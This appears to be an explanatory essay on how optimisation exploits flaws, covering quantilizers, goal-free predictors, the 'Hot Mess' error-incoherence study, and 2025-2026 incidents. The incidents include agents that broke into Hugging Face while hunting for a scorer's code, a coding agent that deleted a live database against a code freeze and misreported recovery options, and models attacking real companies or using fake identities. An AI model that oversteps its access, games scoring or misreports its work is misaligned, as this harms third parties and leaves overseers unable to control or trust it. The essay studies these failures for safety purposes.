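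*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms producing unexpected results. In several of them, random mutation and selection exploited a bug in a simulator, although the algorithm had only a scoring rule and a source of random changes.

Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator approximated motion in small time steps, which caused errors that hardly mattered for ordinary movements. But selection for speed favoured creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts, because this accumulated the errors as free energy, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. When Sims selected for jumping instead, some creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air.

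A case from 1997 looks more dangerous. Robert Feldt wanted to evolve software that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately found nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, though the force would presumably have torn a real aircraft apart.

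Two other cases did damage outside a simulated world, though only to computer files and programs. A program-repair algorithm scored candidate programs by comparing their output with the correct answers, stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to it and all its competitors. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to expand their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

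Correcting a flaw in a model sometimes led the algorithm to another one. William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next result violated a different physical law.

A safety filter can also become part of the selection. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested every mutant separately and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received them. The organisms did not need to understand the test, because the filter removed the fast ones that failed it.

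The researchers submitted 90 stories, and Lehman and colleagues chose the best ones, so the collection can't show how often evolutionary algorithms exploit bugs. But it does show that bugs can be exploited without anyone intending it. In terms of the table above, the bugs ranked at the very top.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to gain from selection while limiting this danger, in a paper for a 2016 workshop (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, meaning how well they are likely to achieve the stated goal, and then picks at random from the top fraction q. This distribution might be actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, in which case a quantilizer with q equal to 1 only imitates people. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a *maximizer*,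 which always picks the highest-scoring action.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative and which the utility leaves out. The average cost under the base distribution is C, the sum of γ(a)·c(a) over all actions. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer picks each of them with probability γ(a)/q and never picks the others. Therefore

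expected cost = (sum of γ(a)·c(a) over the top fraction) / q ≤ C/q

The inequality holds because including the remaining actions can only add to the sum. For q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times the base cost. If people's actions do €1 of hidden damage on average, the quantilizer's actions do at most €100 on average. The average reaches €100 only if all the damage comes from the top 1 percent of actions, and it stays at €1 if the damage is unrelated to the ranking.

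Best-of-100 has the same bound, because it also makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. But the quantilizer's choice outscores 99.5 percent of the base distribution on average, compared with 99.0 percent for best-of-100. As the forum post *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that no strategy with the same bound achieves a higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

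There is no such bound for a maximizer. If people take the highest-scoring action only once in a billion times, that action could do €1 billion of hidden damage and the average damage per human action would still be only €1. If people never take the action, their average doesn't include its damage at all. The post argues that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions doesn't solve the problem, because the maximizer still settles on one action, which may be the harmful one.

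A quantilizer can also select too strongly. Suppose an action's benefit is the share of the base distribution that it outscores, and the average hidden cost is 0.001 on the same scale. The quantilizer's guaranteed value, its benefit minus the largest possible hidden cost, is then

1 − q/2 − 0.001/q

Imitating people guarantees a net benefit of 0.499, and picking from the top 4.5 percent guarantees 0.955. Picking from the top 0.1 percent guarantees almost nothing, because the hidden harm could cancel out the benefit. As with best-of-n, a moderate amount of selection is best.

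### What the quantilizer's bound leaves out

How much protection the bound gives depends on how rare harmful actions are in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap, which is very likely to be safe if one apple is rotten but much less safe if many are. If one base action in 200 is harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose a harmful action half the time.

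*Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that a quantilizer that uses a language model as its source of humanlike actions can lose its guarantee relative to normal human behaviour, and that the actions it selects may be more like those of very capable or even deceptive agents. The post also predicts that quantilizing would improve performance less than simply using a larger model.

Small risks also add up over many decisions, as they do with repeated random errors. The risk can be greater when decisions build on one another. Suppose a harmful plan needs three steps, each of which people take one time in 100, so they would complete it by chance one time in a million. If each step makes up the top 1 percent of the options at that point, a quantilizer that chooses step by step with q = 0.01 will carry out the plan every time. If it ranks whole plans instead, it will choose this one at most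 one time in 10,000. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and finds that the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

The bound also requires that hidden effects are never benefits. If half of all base actions had a hidden benefit of €1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of €1,000, the average hidden cost would be zero, but a quantilizer could still pick only from the costly half.

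Developers may reject weak optimization because it makes their systems less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes its rationale: finding a loophole takes more optimization than finding the behaviour the designer wanted. According to the paper, general limits on optimization are unlikely to be worthwhile because they would restrict all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part. The cases from evolutionary algorithms cast doubt on the idea itself. Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often easier to find than the intended solution. Feldt's algorithm found the overflow almost at once, so limiting its search wouldn't have helped much.

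### Predictors without goals

A more radical proposal is to build AI systems that don't choose their outputs for their effects. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system poses the danger of a rogue agent only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals, meaning preferences among outcomes. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals and hardly any ability to act. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

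Several features are meant to keep goals from developing. The training would use fixed data and never reward the system for changing anything in the world. The system would keep no memory between questions. Most importantly, each question would have one correct probability, given the data and the initial assumptions, so the system would have no freedom to pick an answer for its consequences. It could still make mistakes, but more computing power would bring its answers closer to the correct ones, whereas more computing power helps a maximizer with a flawed goal find the flaws.

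Predictions can still influence the world. An election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the predictor effectively chooses between them. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

Controlling what users do with the answers is harder. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer, and include the result in the next question. The predictor and the surrounding software would together act as an agent, although the predictor would still have no goal.

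Best-of-n sampling could also create a similar problem. A program could request 1,000 plans for winning a contract, use the predictor to estimate each plan's chance of success, and carry out the plan with the highest estimate. If one plan in a million involves something like sabotaging a competitor, and such plans are the most likely to succeed, the program would choose sabotage up to one time in 1,000. Honest predictions would not prevent this, and greater accuracy would make the program less likely to miss a harmful plan that works.

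Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of the Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a question or an answer leads to harm, considering different interpretations of the safety rules, and withhold the answer if that probability is above some threshold. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. It would apply a stricter threshold if it was unsure of its estimate.

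In principle this addresses the right condition, because a harmful plan that the guardrail recognises can no longer be selected, however well it scores. But selection can then favour the harmful plans that the guardrail misses. If it misses one in 100, the risk in the example falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A user who requests 100,000 plans instead of 1,000 raises the risk back to one in 1,000. A user who learns from each refusal may need far fewer plans, much as Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his test. A second copy of the same system may also miss the same problems as the first, as language models that check one another often do.

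The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it has no measurements of how many harmful answers such a guardrail would miss. A guardrail also can't stop someone who runs their own copy of the predictor without it. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone won't prevent misuse, and also call for laws and international treaties.

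## How random the mistakes of AI models are

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. On other questions it makes the same mistake every time. The mistakes that vary can look like random errors, and those that repeat can look like signs of a wrong goal, since a system with a goal should keep steering toward it. Some researchers have tried to measure which kind dominates in capable models.

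### The hot mess theory

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because people, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are a "hot mess" of conflicting and changing aims. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test this, he asked acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning to rank 60 organisms, people, institutions and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence, and six others by how well a single fixed goal could explain each one's behaviour.

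Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entries to be less coherent. But the survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot experiment. He also noted that an agent could become more effective even as it became less coherent. In his rough formula, effectiveness is ability multiplied by the share of that ability the agent uses coherently. If ability grows tenfold while that share falls from 80 to 40 percent, the agent becomes five times as effective.

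### Bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a task into two parts. Bias is the error that remains after averaging many attempts, and variance is how far the individual attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

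error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

When a model either passes (1) or fails (0) a task, its average result is p, the share of attempts that pass. This is 1 − p short of a pass, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to an error of 1 − p.

Suppose two models each fail half of their attempts at a set of ten tasks. One always fails the same five tasks and passes the others, while the other model has a 50 percent chance of failing any task on any attempt.

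| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same five tasks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails every task half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

The models have the same average score but behave very differently in use. If a user can check the results and try again, ten attempts give the unpredictable model a 99.9 percent chance of passing any task, while the predictable one never passes five of them. But if a single failure can do serious harm, the predictable model is safe on the other five tasks, while the unpredictable one will probably fail at least once on each of the ten.

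On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which simplifies to p, the success rate. A model that passes 90 percent of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 90 percent, no matter how it fails.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used versions of the formula that also account for which wrong answers the model gives. The results depend heavily on the version. A model that guesses at random among four options has an error-incoherence of 50 percent with squared errors, but about 93 percent with the logarithmic version they mainly used.

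### Thirty attempts at each question

The team tested reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The models, current in the summer of 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. Each model attempted every question or task at least 30 times.

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The team asked each question 30 times, three times after each of ten different sets of example questions. The variance therefore includes the effect of irrelevant changes in context as well as randomness in the model's choice of words. The coding tasks were 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with automated tests to check the solutions.

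Another set of questions covered safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. These questions measure a model's answers about itself, which may differ from what it would do.

The team also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The team knew exactly where that point was, so it could measure whether a network headed for the wrong place or just moved unreliably.

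### Longer reasoning, larger models

On every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. Because hard questions tend to need more reasoning, the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more incoherent. Raising the reasoning budget in a model's settings had a weaker, opposite effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4.

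The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, because bias fell faster than variance. The trend was noisy, and the Llama 3 family did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions. In the experiment with small networks, bias also fell much faster than variance as network size increased, so the networks learned the right goal before they could reach it reliably.

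Some of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may come from the formula itself. If a larger model passes a hard task 40 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, its error-incoherence on that task rises from 10 to 40 percent, even though the model has improved. On easy questions, larger models may have eliminated most occasional slips, leaving errors caused by misleading questions and by mistakes in the answer key. The team assumed that the key was always right, so a model that correctly disagrees with it every time appears biased.

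Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, reduces variance but not bias. An experiment with o4-mini on the science questions, using averages of up to 32 answers, confirmed this. If a model's error is half bias² and half variance, averaging ten independent attempts reduces the error by 45 percent and lowers error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, from 50 to 9 percent. Averaging is hard with actions in the real world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

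From these results, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue badly chosen training objectives, and recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Their experiments reveal little about that danger because the tasks had clear correct answers.

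### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism, RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the technical term has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. If bias adds 0.000001 to a model's error and variance adds 0.001, the model's error-incoherence is 99.9 percent, but it is almost always right and could still pursue a harmful goal competently. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

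One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team revised its blog post, and the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website now uses "error incoherence". Another member of the team apologised for sloppy passages in the post but defended the central inference. He argued that an unwanted goal is less likely to lead to behaviour that poses a coordinated threat if the goal differs between copies of a model and changes over time.

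RobertM also objected that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger. For the Gemma 3 models on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. The reply was that two of the three lines of evidence, the 2023 survey and the experiment with small networks, showed a clear rise. But the survey recorded opinions and the networks were tiny, so the mixed results from language models deserve more weight. The revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent.

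Another objection, from RobertM, was that the paper practically assumes away deceptive models that hide a harmful goal. The team replied that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but while it behaves well to pass tests, its only visible errors may be ordinary slips.

Variation can also be deliberate. A commenter pointed out that randomising is often the best strategy in games, as in rock-paper-scissors. A burglar who looks for an unlocked window every night may use a different one each time, but every entry is still optimized.

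Another critic questioned the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. A long argument may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one does. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The correlation between length and variation would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of how AI models fail in general.

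A model can fail a hard task every time and still have an error-incoherence of zero, if it always fails in the same way. It is therefore less convincing to object that the result was obvious because harder tasks lead to more mistakes.

A third critic argued that the measure combines several types of failure with different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction during a long task, fail to look for information that would have revealed a danger, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The critic proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision, and separately giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Any failures that remained after both changes would be bad choices made despite understanding the situation. This would be a useful experiment, but the post reported no results. Some of these failures may also be consistent rather than random,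 since an agent that never checks for a danger could make the same mistake every time.

### Repeated runs of newer models

No one seems to have fully repeated the experiment with 2026 models. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, still lists collecting repeated runs of recent models as a future step, which would let researchers separate variation between runs from task difficulty and model ability.

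Related studies show that newer agents vary a lot. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each on the 500 coding tasks and found that runs diverged within the first few percent of the text. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied 11 families of frontier models and concluded that capable agents often fail because they gradually drift from the usual way of solving a task. Small departures that accumulate would help explain why errors vary more on longer tasks.

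A model's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. In *AgentLens* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet the standard deviation of its overall score was less than one point out of 100.

Other failures recur. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found that inconsistent behaviour was associated with wrong answers, but that on hard questions agents sometimes settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 attempts at research tasks by eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In 78 percent of the attempts, the agent claimed more than its results supported. Each model tried each task only once, so the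 study can't separate bias from variance, but it shows that a few kinds of failure were very common.

### Variable errors can be concentrated

Error-incoherence doesn't weigh errors by the damage they do, and a high value doesn't mean that errors are spread evenly over all possible actions. If an agent maintaining a computer system could mistakenly delete a database, we can't tell from a high value alone how likely it is to do so.

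| Agent | Attempts that fail | Error-incoherence (pass or fail) | Chance of deleting the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly over 1,000 wrong actions | 10% | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Errors spread evenly over 5 wrong actions, including deletion | 10% | 90% | 1 in 50 |
| Always makes the same harmless mistake | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always deletes the database | 100% | 0% | Certain |

The first two agents fail equally often and have the same error-incoherence, but the second is 200 times as likely to delete the database. Even the squared-error formula for multiple-choice questions would give them nearly the same values, 95 and 94 percent.

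A capable agent's errors are probably more like those of the second agent, because training makes sensible-looking actions likely and nonsensical ones rare. An agent that typed random characters would mostly produce error messages, much as random files fail a program's first check, but a well-formed command in the wrong place would run. Such an error can be random, in the sense that nothing selected it for the damage it does, and still be far more dangerous than an arbitrary string of characters.

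Rare variable errors are also easy to miss. A short random test, such as 30 attempts, will usually miss a disastrous mistake that an agent makes once in 1,000 attempts. Hägele and colleagues found 30 attempts enough to estimate averages over many questions, but they note that more attempts at a single question may turn up rare answers. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that incoherence is less likely to come as a surprise than a hidden goal, because it would be obvious at every stage of development, but this is true only of frequent incoherence.

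*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency and the severity of failures as separate parts of reliability. An agent that makes many small mistakes could still stay within a limit on catastrophic failures, like the one for aircraft, while an agent that makes very few mistakes could exceed it.

Averaging a model's repeated attempts dilutes a rare error, but keeping only the highest-scoring attempt, as in best-of-n sampling, can make the error more likely to take effect. Selection makes no difference if the model always gives the same answer.

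### Consistent errors need not have an aim

AI models can be consistently wrong without pursuing a goal, for example because they lack an ability or misunderstand the task. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tested how well coding agents improve software without changing what it does. One agent using GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 in all five runs, which the paper attributes to consistently limited performance. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes some coding failures as "confident, consistent, and silent", so repeating the task would not expose them.

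Even a system that only makes predictions can have such errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models gave consistent probabilities for related statements. Two models were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average, but others contradicted themselves even after the questions were reworded. The paper warns that a system like the proposed Scientist AI, which combines many such judgements, would inherit errors that further sampling can't remove.

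Repeating a task under identical conditions is a poor test for a hidden goal, because a system pursuing a goal might take a different route each time and still end up in the same place. It would be more informative to block the model's usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same unwanted result. A clock that runs fast has a consistent error but no goal, so it would not adjust in this way.

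Consistent errors can be more dangerous than variable ones when many copies of a model are in use. If a million copies each attempt a task once, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making some mistake, about 1,000 of them will make it. If the mistake is consistent, every copy that receives the triggering input makes it, so an input that many copies receive can make them all fail together, which is a common-cause failure. Consistency also helps an attacker, who can find the input once and use it against every copy. It helps the developer too, who can reproduce the mistake and check whether a correction has worked.

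## AI agents that damaged real systems without hostile aims

An AI agent is a model that can run commands on a computer and act on the results, so it can do a lot of damage, unlike a model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, agents damaged or broke into real systems although nobody had asked them to do harm. Some incidents were caused by a wrong command. In others, agents spent hours or days looking for a way to complete a task and exploited weaknesses in other people's systems in the process.

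### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to go ahead without his approval.

The agent already had access to the database. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit and used its built-in database. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, with no technical barrier to enforce it. Replit responded by automatically separating the database that developers experiment on from the one with live data.

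Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. The agent had told him that a rollback could not restore the database. Replit had already documented that rollbacks cover database changes, as The Stack points out. The wrong advice could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on the data.

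Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked". The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. The deletion may have been a random error, or the agent may have chosen it to fix some other problem, which would make it an optimized action that scored well on the wrong measure. One run can't show which it was, or whether the agent would repeat the mistake, which is what error-incoherence measures.

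A few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out, according to Vanlightly.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents that fetched software from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents gained administrator rights on the server and used it so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its stored data. The agents relied on the server, so they had little to gain from the outage, which also led staff to discover the break-in.

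### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were using the new server to pass messages to one another. By 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a security flaw and must use that particular flaw to obtain a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

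OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to the records for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board that one agent had set up. About 700 took part in the attack.

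Most of the tasks they discussed were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one of the other 700.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaws. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would examine the record of their work and reject such flags. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 percent mainly sought to understand the scorer or get its source code, and about 30 percent mainly sought solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report puts more weight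 on the search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible, because 97 of the 100 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The percentages are rough, because the researchers did not have time to check them carefully and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

The agents had optimized for a scoring program that they believed would examine the records. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not use such a program, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

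At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 workers, the units that process datasets for its live service. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July.

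OpenAI's summary of the harm lists things the agents accessed or copied, but nothing they destroyed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Someone who wanted to do damage could presumably have used the same access to delete data or tamper with models that other companies download. No one has tested this, but if it is right, the agents reached a weak point about as effectively as an attacker would have, then did much less damage than they could have because damage was of no use to them.

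### Anthropic's review and the British tests

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the tests.

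| Model | Runs | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data at a company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and obtained a security company's credentials | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
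| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reasonably describes how the runs began, since the models had been told to attack and given false information about where they were. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model did not stop in any of its four runs, though it argued in only two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise.

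The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in late July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
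|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In a passage from its technical paper quoted by Willison, AISI writes that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

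Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. A genie in a story grants the wish in a way the person would never have agreed to.

### What capability adds without a goal

A capable agent's mistakes can do more harm than random errors even if it has no goal, because its actions are usually valid. The Replit agent's commands were well formed and it had permission to run them, so the database carried them out. The incidents support this explanation more clearly than any other account of how capability might make mistakes worse. But the damage depended just as much on access. If the test and production databases had been separate, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

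An agent's knowledge of a system may also make its mistakes more likely to hit the parts that matter. Suppose a project consists of 9,999 unimportant files and one database, and a mistake deletes one of these 10,000 items. If the item is random, one mistake in 10,000 deletes the database. But if a tenth of the agent's work involves the database, and mistakes are equally likely at any point in the work and delete whatever the agent is working on, one mistake in ten deletes it. That is a thousand times as often, although the agent never aimed to delete the database. This is an argument rather than a finding, because none of the incidents provides a measurement of how mistakes were distributed.

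The agents in these incidents used knowledge to guide deliberate searches, though not always correctly. The OpenAI agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful records, which no random process would have done, but they were wrong about the scorer. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name matched that of the fictional one.

Speed gives an agent more tries. Anthropic's internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. A person checking ten a day would need two and a half years to get through that many. But a program that picked 9,000 targets at random might also have found a vulnerable one, so the scan does not show that the agent did better than chance with the same number of tries. The outage of 4 July also depended on quantity, since it took a large volume of requests to bring the server down.

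### What a task adds

An agent with a task looks for a way around a barrier, whereas a random error simply stops there. In May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training tasks needed files from the internet that it could not reach. It kept looking for another route and tried unsuccessfully to get out through the package server. Other agents later began leaving notes for one another on that server. After OpenAI closed the routes it had discovered by July, agents found new ones within days. Mythos 5 likewise failed several times to open an account before it found a way to publish its package.

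OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when it let them reason for longer, which suggests that persistence itself raises the risk. Agents sometimes take unsanctioned actions even when a task has a permitted solution. Some of AISI's agents wrongly believed that no such solution existed, but others had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

Having a task also leads agents to keep using methods that work. On 11 July, one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and others shared it on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. A different agent later ran its own code on the servers, and hundreds of others built on that.

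To see how much sharing can matter, suppose an intrusion requires four discoveries, one after another, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of making any one of them.

| Who is searching | Chance that someone makes all four discoveries |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in 100 million |
| 700 agents working separately | 7 in 1 million |
| 700 agents that share each discovery | 99.6% |

Requiring several faults at once therefore protects a system much less against agents that can save each partial success and pass it on than against chance. Real agents' chances of success aren't equal and independent, so only this general pattern applies to the actual intrusion.

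Training had also selected for some of the agents' habits before the test began. OpenAI found training runs in which agents earned rewards after getting into parts of their environment they weren't supposed to reach, and this probing became more common as training continued. The best-of-n bound doesn't limit this effect, because training selects over many rounds.

The assigned task doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some, including one with a very large budget left, gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done that. OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together through an official tool. That is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training, so they can't confirm it.

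### Agents that recognised the danger

Capability can also prevent harm, because an agent that understands what a step would do can decide against it. Anthropic's internal model stopped without being told to. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another could have restarted or deleted machines but chose not to on ethical grounds. A third objected to a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

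These were exceptions. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what an agent did. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. A scan of about 1,300 transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

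Anthropic observes that the newest of its three models behaved best, which might mean that more advanced models respond better. But it warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

A model with the same capability can pose very different amounts of risk depending on how it is set up. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, the rate at which a model broke into off-limits infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products instead of the bare test setup. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, so the result needs independent confirmation. Lemkin's code freeze showed that instructions alone can't be relied on.

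### Why the incidents don't give a rate

We can't calculate how often agents cause harm without knowing how many runs were harmless, and companies rarely publish the number of sessions in which an agent had dangerous access and nothing went wrong. Suppose there are 100 known cases of agents deleting live data. The rate could be one in 1,000 if there were 100,000 sessions, or one in 100,000 if there were 10 million.

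The number of harmful runs is also uncertain. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Some records of known incidents are wrong, too. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an automated explanation that calls the data loss permanent, although Lemkin had recovered the data.

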